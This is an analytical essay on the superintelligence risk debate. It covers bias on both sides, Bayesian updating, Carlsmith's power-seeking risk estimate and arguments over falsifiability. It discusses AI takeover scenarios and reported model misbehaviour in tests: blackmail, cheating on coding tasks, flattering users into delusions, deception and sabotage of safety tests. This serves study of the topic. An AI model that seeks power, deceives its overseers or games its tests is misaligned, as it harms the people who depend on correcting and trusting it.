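# Bias on both sides of the superintelligence debate, and how to assess its claims fairly

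## The dispute and what a charge of bias means

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Nobody has built it yet, though many leading AI companies say they intend to. Researchers, executives and commentators have argued for years over whether it would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned are people who think the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is substantial, while sceptics think it is very small, very distant or impossible to estimate meaningfully.

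The two camps also accuse each other of bias. The investor Marc Andreessen has described some of those who warn about AI as company heads who would profit from rules that shut out smaller rivals. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) collects this charge and several others. On the opposite side, a blog post called *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) attributes the popularity of a well-known sceptical essay to readers wanting it to be true. After the blogger Scott Alexander complained that critics explained his fears by his sex and lifestyle, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, distinguished attacking an idea from attacking a person. Accusations like these are easy to make but hard to check, and even accurate ones provide less information about AI than they seem to.

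### The two cases in brief

Yudkowsky and Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the starkest case for concern about superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their institute has studied the problem for decades. They argue that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals of their own, that those goals will put them in conflict with humans, and that a superintelligence would easily win such a conflict. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they conclude that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. A review in Lawfare called the thesis unproven because it depends on how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

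People can be concerned while being much less confident than that. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Many thousands of people have signed the statement since it came out in October 2025. Its preamble lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to "potential human extinction", so we can't tell from a signature how likely the signer thinks extinction is.

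Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the fullest short statement of the sceptics' case in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that a long causal chain connects what an AI system can do to its effects on society. Benefits and harms arrive when people deploy a system, and deployment is slow. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, in institutions, laws and working habits, and a system cannot remove those by improving its own design. They also think that keeping AI under control does not require perfecting its goals first and does not look especially hard. They are sceptical only about the catastrophe, and they reject the label "AI skeptics" because they compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects.

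Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the length of software tasks AI can complete with 50% reliability has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. In November 2026 a mathematician working with the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. This progress doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, because they predicted slow effects even if capabilities kept improving. Their secondary claim, that researchers were nowhere close to self-improving AI, now looks weaker. Williams cites an assessment by the research organisation METR that Anthropic's models have improved at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration is probably due to AI itself. Williams still sympathises with the sceptics.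 He accepts the predicted direction of AI progress but doubts the predicted speed and scale, though he concedes that he knows of no conclusive argument for his doubts.

### More than two camps

People disagree about whether AI will transform society at all, a question that comes before whether it could cause a catastrophe. Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University, studied this disagreement and left aside whether the transformation would be good or bad. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses humans across a range of tasks. They call people who expect AGI to remake society "transformationalists" and people who doubt this "skeptics", and they find a strong and a weak form of each. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a strong transformationalist, thinks the change is inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a weak transformationalist, thinks it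 is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. Weak skeptics forecast by the same methods but expect progress to follow a different curve, usually one that levels off. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, see little point in long-range forecasts of technology.

Fisher and Severini trace the split to three questions that technical knowledge of today's AI does not settle:

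- Is intelligence without biology possible, and would anyone recognise it?
- How far ahead can people sensibly predict technology?
- Will innovations outpace the bottlenecks that hold them up, keep level with them, or fall behind?

If innovation outpaces its bottlenecks, it feeds on itself and growth explodes. If it keeps pace with them, growth is steady, and if it falls behind, growth stagnates. Two people who expect different outcomes will interpret the same test result differently, even if neither is swayed by what they want to be true.

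That much seems right, but Fisher and Severini go too far in treating the questions as more or less closed to evidence. A measured speed-up in AI research caused by AI, for example, should change someone's view on the third question. They also place a heavy burden of proof on transformationalists by requiring them to defend exponential progress over the very long run. But a person can expect AGI soon based on the past few years' trends, without any theory of history.

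Separating the question of transformation from the question of disaster reveals a third camp, made up of people who expect the transformation and welcome it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2021 of a future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". This camp agrees with the concerned about how powerful AI will become and with the sceptics about catastrophe. Evidence of fast progress therefore supports it about as well as it supports the concerned, which people miss when they treat every new AI result as evidence for one of only two sides.

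A fourth camp thinks the quarrel takes attention from harms that are already happening. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, put this position for AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group whose work covers algorithmic discrimination, election misinformation and the conditions of workers who train AI. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to the outsized attention given to both salvation and doom. They argue that people who talk about superintelligence treat one speculative future as given and plan everything else around it. They also argue that probabilities for unprecedented events are personal judgements presented as measurements, and that once somebody multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by a virtually infinite line of future generations, no present wrong can matter as much. They add that a focus on far-off catastrophe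 is convenient for AI companies because it leaves current business models alone. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, likewise objects to technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to make it safe.

The complaint about multiplication applies to people who grant that the risk is tiny and want to act on it anyway, but not to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think disaster is the default outcome. The charge of convenience doesn't fit everyone who is concerned either, since the ban that the Future of Life Institute wants would forbid what many leading companies say they are trying to build. But these replies don't address AlgorithmWatch's central point, which is about priorities. Someone could put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% and still agree that regulators neglect discrimination.

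### Four meanings of "biased"

Accusers in all these camps use one word for at least four different things.

Motivated reasoning is handling evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. The classic account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), distinguishes two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer and choose the methods they think most appropriate, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer and choose the methods most likely to yield it. The second group still need a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, so they search their memories and build arguments for one, and if they fail they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. A student who wants to believe in her academic future may recall more of her successes than her failures without noticing that her search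 was lopsided. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this. So sincerity does not rebut a charge of bias, and a respectable-looking argument does little to rebut it.

Both sides can be guilty of motivated reasoning, even though hardly anyone wants humanity to die out. Kunda counts any wish that concerns the outcome of the reasoning as a motive, and Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, think the most likely trigger is a threat to a person's identity or self-image. A researcher who has warned about AI for twenty years has something to lose if the danger is small, as does a critic who has mocked such warnings for ten years if the danger is large.

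Someone has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose money, status or power depending on what is concluded. This gives others a reason to look for distortion, but it doesn't show that there is any. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes online critics who accuse people warning about AI of running a paid influence campaign, and argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the accusation for their own reasons. The critics' accusation and Johnston's argument could both be true.

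Selection effects can bias a result even when every individual is honest and careful, because the people or cases observed were not a random sample. Bostrom based his expected date for human-level AI on expert surveys, and Fisher and Severini point out that people who answer a survey about AGI probably already think AGI is worth worrying about. In the later of the surveys they discuss, 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run.

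The last meaning of bias is ordinary error that doesn't come from wishful thinking. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, fitted a levelling curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put the current American figure at about 92%. Adams overestimated growth and Modis underestimated it, and attachment to a favourite curve is enough to explain both errors. Moods probably belong here too, since a low mood can make a forecast more pessimistic without the forecaster wanting that result. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has linked his own worry about extinction to being "mildly depressed".

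Motivated reasoning and ordinary error are the hardest pair to tell apart. Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s reinterpreted all the research on motivated reasoning without appealing to motives, arguing that people reached flattering conclusions because those conclusions fitted what they already believed. Hutmacher and colleagues report that the difficulty persists, because what people want to be true is usually also what they believe. Psychologists have built tests that try to separate the two, but people who allege bias in the AI debate rarely use them.

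### What the origin of a belief can show

Even a well-founded charge of bias does not show that the biased person is wrong. The reference entry *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) defines the genetic fallacy as concluding that a claim is true or false solely from where it came from. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the example of smoking bans. The Nazis introduced one, but this has no bearing on whether smoking is harmful, because overwhelming independent evidence shows that it is.

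Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why a belief's origin can more easily support it than refute it. If a belief came from a reliable process, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight, it is probably true. If it came from an unreliable process, the believer has only lost a reason for holding it. Inferring that the belief is false would require an "anti-reliable" process, one that produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement sees little reason to think that wishful thinking is anti-reliable.

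The origin of a claim does matter when the evidence for it is somebody's word. The online essay *The Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. A person who cannot work through the possible games trusts its move because of how its program searches them. Most people are in roughly the same position when an AI researcher says a system is dangerous or safe. Her motives affect how far they should trust her verdict, unless she gives an argument they can follow and check. Real statements tend to fall in between, with an argument anyone can inspect resting on a premise ("from what I saw inside the company") that outsiders have to take on trust.

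### Bayes' rule in odds form

How much to discount such a verdict is a question with a mathematical answer. A person's prior is the probability she gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule says:

> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

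Suppose a reader gives a claim about AI danger a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. An expert then says the claim is true. If the expert would say so 60% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3. The new odds are 3 to 9, and the probability rises to 25%.

If the reader then learns that the expert leans towards alarm, and would say the same thing 80% of the time if the claim were true and 40% of the time if it were false, the ratio falls to 2 and the probability to about 18%. If the expert would have sounded the alarm equally often in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the reader is back at 10%. She does not drop below 10%, because testimony the expert was equally likely to give in both cases is not evidence against the claim.

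The same arithmetic applies to a sceptic. If an expert calls the claim false 20% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is one third, and the expert's denial lowers the reader's probability from 10% to about 3.6%. If the reader then learns that this expert would have called the claim false whether or not it was true, the probability returns to 10%, and the reader has no reason to raise it further.

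She can apply the rule to each new piece of evidence, as long as she adjusts each ratio for what the earlier pieces already showed. If ten experts all rely on one survey, for example, she can't count their opinions as ten separate ratios of 3.

### Three questions that accusers run together

Whether both sides are biased is a question about people and how they came to their views. The answer may depend on which of the four meanings of "bias" is used. For example, people worried about superintelligence might be more subject to selection effects, and sceptics to conflicts of interest.

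The symmetry thesis is the hypothesis that opposing groups are biased to about the same degree. Finding bias in both groups is not enough to establish it, just as finding that two households are in debt does not show that they owe the same amount.

If the alarmed expert and the reassuring expert both turn out to be uninformative, the reader who began by giving the claim a 10% probability stays at 10%. Equal bias gives her no reason to move to 50%, or to treat the two positions as equally well supported. If one expert turns out to be much more biased than the other, she should discount that expert's word more heavily, and then examine the arguments and observations that do not depend on anyone's word.

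## Stating the claim, its parts and what would count against it

"AI may destroy humanity" is too vague to test, but people still give it probabilities, known as "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, gives no percentage but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

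These people may well be answering different questions. The figures come without dates, and humanity could recover from some catastrophic outcomes. Hinton himself says that anybody who estimates such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". An assessor needs a claim that both camps would read the same way before asking whether either camp exaggerates.

### Outcome, date and conditions

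Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, stated such a claim in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity because they seek power in ways nobody intended. He used the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which includes futures in which people survive but have permanently lost control. He chose 2070 partly because many of his readers can expect to live to see whether the claim comes true.

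The choice of date can change the answer a lot. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares is far more pessimistic than Carlsmith, but he would give humanity much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070.

Defining an outcome narrowly makes a claim easier to test, but it can also make the person making the claim seem less worried than they are. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) at 2.6%. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the same blogger gave an 8% chance of catastrophe from people misusing an AI that does what it is told. Because a narrow estimate can mislead in this way, a commenter in the forum thread *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* asked Carlsmith to publish his estimate of the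 total risk from AI.

A claim's conditions matter as much as the outcome it predicts. Harms stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares defend a conditional claim, that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods. Whether anyone will build it is a separate question, and they hope nobody does. Someone who expects a worldwide ban and someone who expects superintelligence to be harmless could both put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, while disagreeing about whether it will be built and what would happen if it were.

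People can also drop a condition without noticing. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, argues that after the release of ChatGPT many people who had asked what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived started asking what would happen *when* it did. An assessor can guard against this by writing out both versions:

The unconditional claim is that by the end of 2070, AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended will have killed or permanently disempowered nearly all humans. The conditional claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence by the end of 2060 with methods like today's, AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended will do this within ten years.

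### The parts of the claim

Either version depends on the answers to several smaller questions:

- **Capability:** Will anyone build AI that outperforms the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, hacking or military planning?
- **Speed:** Will AI go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months, or over decades?
- **Goals:** Will such systems want things that conflict with what people want?
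- **Lethal ability:** Could they kill or overpower humanity while people, perhaps with AI of their own, try to stop them?
- **Response:** Will people notice the danger and act in time?

A critic can reject one part of the claim without rejecting the others. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes mathematical arguments that agents with a wide variety of goals will seek power. If he is right, the case that AI systems will have dangerous goals loses one of its supports, but the arguments about capability and speed are unaffected. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the question of goals into whether AI systems will know when they are in training, whether they will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and whether they will seek power to achieve those goals. Researchers can already test whether today's systems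 know when they are in training.

Williams describes a "superintelligence perspective" made of three predictions: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. He distinguishes the direction of each prediction from its speed and scale. Someone who says that deep learning is about to hit a wall disputes the direction, while someone who expects slower self-improvement, a more uneven superintelligence and a more gradual transformation disputes only the speed and scale. Williams thinks the strongest sceptical arguments all dispute only the speed and scale.

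Doubts about speed mostly change the expected date. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060, rather than in 2030 as its builders do, still accepts the capability part of a claim about 2070. A slower pace does help indirectly because, as Carlsmith says, it gives people more experience with failures and more time to correct them. Doubts about scale can undermine the claim directly, since an AI only slightly better than the best humans might be unable to defeat all of them. None of these doubts is evidence about what the AI will want.

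### Choosing a starting probability

Calculation can settle some doomsday claims. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the bomb could set the atmosphere on fire, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Maciej Cegłowski, who opens his sceptical talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) with this story, notes that they trusted their answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable equations for superintelligence, so people base their prior on a comparison class, a set of past cases that seem similar, and each side can pick a set that supports its view.

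Sceptics compare AI with earlier technologies such as electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people live. But the superintelligence perspective predicts the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years. Williams argues that crazy things rarely happen and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Carlsmith is also drawn to this reasoning, and suspects that visions of the future "of this type" are generally wrong.

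People who worry about superintelligence compare AI to a species more intelligent than humans. They argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, not because they are stronger. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice.

Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from past cases, shows how much the choice of comparison cases matters. If something happened in none of *n* comparable cases, the rule gives it a chance of 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) in the next one. Someone who compares AI with 20 world-changing technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, gets 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. Someone who compares it with 2,000 ordinary inventions gets about 0.05%. The two estimates differ about ninetyfold, though neither set of cases includes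 an extinction. The choice of cases can also push the estimate up. Someone who lists only species that a cleverer species displaced has picked the cases by their outcome, and will get a number close to 100%.

I don't expect the two sides to agree on one reference class, and they don't need to, because each class fits a different part of the claim. Electricity and the internet are good evidence about how quickly societies adopt a technology, but poor evidence about goals, since neither makes plans. The chimpanzees' situation shows what a more capable agent can do to a less capable one when their interests conflict. It shows little about whether people will build an agent whose interests conflict with theirs, because chimpanzees didn't steer human evolution, while people control much of how they build AI, as Carlsmith points out.

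The prior still has a large effect on the final answer. Suppose two people start at 1% and 30%, and both accept a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The first ends at about 3% and the second at about 56%, and neither has mishandled the evidence. An assessor who can't choose between two reasonable priors should run the calculation with both and report both results.

Disputes about who bears the burden of proof are often about priors. In the thread on Carlsmith's draft, Rob Bensinger objected that giving disaster a 5% chance means being about 95% confident that it won't happen, which he called "an awful lot of confidence". Carlsmith took the worry seriously but didn't find it a forceful argument on its own, and said that 5% sometimes seemed too high to him. He's right that restating a 5% chance as 95% confidence adds no evidence, and people are rightly 95% confident that many particular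 disasters won't happen.

The sceptical version of the move is to demand scientific proof. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are informative. Such strict rules help establish facts that people can agree on whatever their priors, but the process is slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated global warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, probably about eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. Cotra accepts that the arguments about superintelligence are speculative, but that does not make them wrong. A regulator may have good reasons to wait for proof, but a lack of proof is no reason to put the probability near zero.

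### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith split his claim into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had come true. His first step concerns AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, they make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power would let them do.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
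| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than systems that would not | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
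| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5% and told readers to treat it as very tentative. When he used low and high values for every step, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%, though in the forum thread he gave the low end as 0.1%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

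Even if someone were certain of the first two steps in the table, Carlsmith's other numbers would give just under 10%. So news that AI is becoming more capable, and that companies badly want to build it, can at most double the original estimate. To go higher, a person has to become more pessimistic about a later step or give weight to disasters that don't follow these six steps. Fast progress might justify more pessimism about a later step, because it leaves less time to respond, but that needs its own argument.

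### Does multiplying the steps bias the answer?

Yudkowsky thinks this style of estimate misleads people, and named the error the "multiple stage fallacy". Harms sets out its three components:

1. People fail to change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have come true.
2. They forget that a disaster could happen by another route, without all the listed steps.
3. They tend to give each step a middling probability, so a long enough list will make anything look unlikely.

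An example illustrates the third component. If someone cautiously gives every step a 70% probability, multiplying them gives about 12% for six steps and about 1.4% for twelve, even if the longer list only splits the same argument into smaller steps.

Harms accuses the blogger Bentham's Bulldog of all three errors. He reached 2.6% by multiplying five probabilities: 90% that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that nobody shuts the AI down after a near miss, and 80% that the AI can then defeat humanity. Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and replied that each of his estimates assumed the earlier failures had happened. He added that people also make the opposite mistake, forgetting to multiply the probabilities of the many things an argument needs to be true.

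Carlsmith had raised most of these worries himself. He rewrote his argument with three steps instead of six, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he had grown used to the longer version and deliberately kept his numbers consistent. He agreed with the critics that his six steps leave out other routes to disaster and so give only a lower bound. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the steps. He doubted in the forum thread that such scenarios made up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, his 5% would become 10%.

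The forecaster Eli Lifland made a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Lifland would rather ask what must go right for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and he thinks Carlsmith's framing pushes estimates of the risk down. The two framings should give the same answer, but people find reasons for each step they list to fail, whether the steps lead to disaster or to safety.

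Listing many ways or times that disaster could happen can also bias an estimate upward. A commenter in the forum thread warned against thinking that disaster must be likely because there are several paths to it, none of them too improbable. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a combined chance of 40%. But the routes are not independent if each one needs, say, an AI that wants to take over. If the chance of such an AI ever existing is 10%, the combined chance cannot exceed 10%, however many routes someone lists. Harms gives a different example, in which someone assigns humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years because 99% sounds reasonable for any one year. Together, those figures imply a 63% chance of extinction.

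The same commenter noted that good forecasters do break questions into steps, often because people overestimate the chance of dramatic events. But the longest chain he remembered using had four steps. Carlsmith argues in defence of the method that forecasting the conclusion directly can hide how many things it requires, and that finding a bias in one method does not make another method better. I find that persuasive. A sensible check is to estimate the probability of the whole claim directly, then from the steps that lead to disaster, then from the steps that lead to safety, and to look for the reason if the three answers differ.

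In any case, multiplication doesn't explain the largest disagreements. Soares put his own numbers into Carlsmith's three-step version and got 77%. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, used the full version and got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. Soares and Carlsmith did the same arithmetic on the same three steps:

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
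| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Deployed dangerous systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| Product | about 5% | 77% | about 17 |

Soares called his figures quick and dirty, and he used a slightly different idea of which systems are dangerous. Even so, the table shows that the two men hardly differ over whether powerful AI is coming. Most of the gap between their estimates comes from what they expect to happen after somebody deploys a system with the wrong goals. That last step is therefore the best place to look for a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main claim.

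### Where opponents part ways

Most people in the debate never fill in a table like this, so others have to reconstruct their reasoning from what they say. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, did this for guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, using 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, and a third checked their work against the source and decided on the final version. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value.

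For existential risk, the researchers made 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from different speakers. The conclusions actually contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. The researchers then used the models to look for the "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers resolved all the others. They compared the kinds of premise in these disagreements with the mix they would expect if people disagreed about each kind in proportion to how often they used it.

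| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy are a typical pair of opponents. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology. LeCun expects capability to arrive gradually and good AI systems to block attacks by bad ones, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and says an existential failure allows no second chance. Across the debate, Koçak and colleagues find that optimists tend to see AI as something people design, while pessimists tend to see it as something whose abilities and failures emerge in ways its makers can't foresee.

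The method has limits. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker left unsaid and the models had to supply. Two human coders checked the results for only thirty speakers, and podcast guests are not a random sample of either camp. The main limit for assessing bias is that the study covers the reasons people give, which may not be the reasons they hold their views. For example, someone who wants AI to be safe can easily state that wish as a forecast.

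Still, the result helps explain why news about AI does so little to settle the debate. Both sides may accept most of the present facts but disagree about what they will lead to. Each can then fit new facts into its own account, and each has noticed the other doing this.

### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's claims are unfalsifiable. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world. They think a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should make predictions about today's systems too. If it only makes predictions about future superintelligence, they argue, it can't be tested until it is too late to matter. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence.

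Barnett and colleagues mainly object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its real goals, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, a coworker's homemade cookies would be compatible with a plot to poison the office. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to anticipate language models, then maintained that their theory had always been compatible with such models.

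Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from current systems, including cases in which AI models blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users into delusions. They see these cases as signs of the "alien drives" their theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are distinctly human, and that such behaviour is rare.

Readers of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum defended the book in two main ways. One reader argued that there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems, so its absence today proves little, and that critics dismiss laboratory demonstrations as artificial when they were only meant to show that the behaviour is possible. Another thought the argument over "alien" goals was a distraction, since a single human with superhuman intelligence and selfish aims would be dangerous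 too. The second reply seems right to me. It weakens the claim that human-like misbehaviour is reassuring, though it also implies that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't need the word "alien".

If a safe AI and a dangerous AI would both act friendly while they are weak, friendliness has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and Yudkowsky and Soares are entitled to mostly ignore it. The cookie example does not refute this, because people have long experience of colleagues and know that poisoners are rare. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. But if they ignore friendliness, their theory must get its support from somewhere else.

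Yudkowsky and Soares get much of it from an analogy with evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but produced creatures that also love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues make a fairly strong case against the analogy. Evolution can act only on genes, which hold very little information compared with a brain and nothing that an organism learns during its lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think it is more like a child's upbringing than like evolution, and upbringing predicts people's values fairly well.

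The two sides also disagree about whether engineers will get more than one try. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers must solve the problem before an AI can kill everyone, because after that a single failure is fatal. Barnett and colleagues expect many intermediate stages, in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They point out that companies made chatbots far more controllable by fixing problems as they appeared. In his earlier comments on Carlsmith, Soares defended a sharper jump, arguing that getting 90% of the way to a working nanomachine doesn't give anyone 90% of its power. Carlsmith answered that aeroplanes also started out bad and then improved steadily. People can test this part of the theory before superintelligence arrives by watching whether dangerous abilities come in small steps or large jumps.

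### The charge that sceptics move the goalposts

Sceptics face the matching accusation that they name something AI can't do, watch AI do it, and then name something harder without becoming any more worried. Cotra recalls that people used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet, or let them run without a human in the loop. People have since done all three. Anyone who was confident because they doubted this would happen should now be less confident.

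El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, deserves credit for stating what he was looking for. In November 2025, he listed three things that the case for catastrophe requires and that nobody had observed: sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that resists correction. He said that human researchers had made every major advance in AI design, and that capability was growing only because people spent more on it. He concluded that sixty years without an intelligence explosion "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism".

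The update should be small, because for most of those sixty years no machine was anywhere near able to improve itself, and both sides would have predicted that nothing would happen. The past year is a better test, because the two sides expected different things from it. METR found that AI itself probably caused most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models. This falls short of the sustained, autonomous process El Louadi described, but it fits badly with his view that people simply buy progress. A sceptic who shared that view in 2025 can reasonably remain one, but should be somewhat less confident.

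People worried about superintelligence also make predictions that can fail. Cotra notes that much speculative writing from ten or fifteen years ago described superintelligence arriving suddenly and without warning, and that what has actually happened is extremely different. People who based their alarm on a sudden arrival should have lowered their estimates of the risk as AI improved publicly, model by model. Some may have had good reasons not to, just as a sceptic may have a good reason to drop a test that AI passed without gaining the broader ability it was meant to measure. But both should admit that the old test failed and offer a new one.

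### Writing the test down first

The remedy for both sides is to write down, before the evidence comes in, which observations would raise their estimate and which would lower it. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, suspects that most people decide what they want to believe and then look for evidence to support it. A written test doesn't prevent this, but it lets other people notice when it happens.

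If making an observation would raise someone's estimate, probability theory requires that failing to make it lower the estimate at least a little. Suppose an assessor gives a 20% probability to the claim that current training methods leave advanced AI with dangerous goals. She plans to check whether, during the next year, testers catch a leading model secretly sabotaging its own safety tests. She thinks the chance of this is 60% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. If testers catch a model doing this, the likelihood ratio is 2 and her probability rises to about 33%. If they don't, the ratio is 40 ÷ 70 and her probability falls to 12.5%. Her overall probability that they would catch one was 36%, so the average of the two results, weighted by how likely each was, is the 20% she started with.

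The two changes in her view needn't be the same size. If sabotage would be very surprising, finding it should change her view a lot, and not finding it should change it very little. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore treat misbehaviour as stronger evidence than good behaviour, but if misbehaviour supports their theory, good behaviour has to count against it at least slightly. Likewise, if years of well-behaved chatbots reassure Barnett and colleagues, some amount of bad behaviour has to worry them, and they should say how much.

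A written test for the whole claim could have an entry for each part:

| Part | Would raise the estimate | Would lower the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI completes research projects lasting months without human correction | Progress on long tasks stalls for two years while spending keeps growing |
| Speed | Each generation of AI shortens the time needed to build the next | Progress stays steady even after AI does most of the research |
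| Goals | Deception in tests persists or becomes harder to detect as models improve | Better models behave well even when they have good reason to think nobody is watching |
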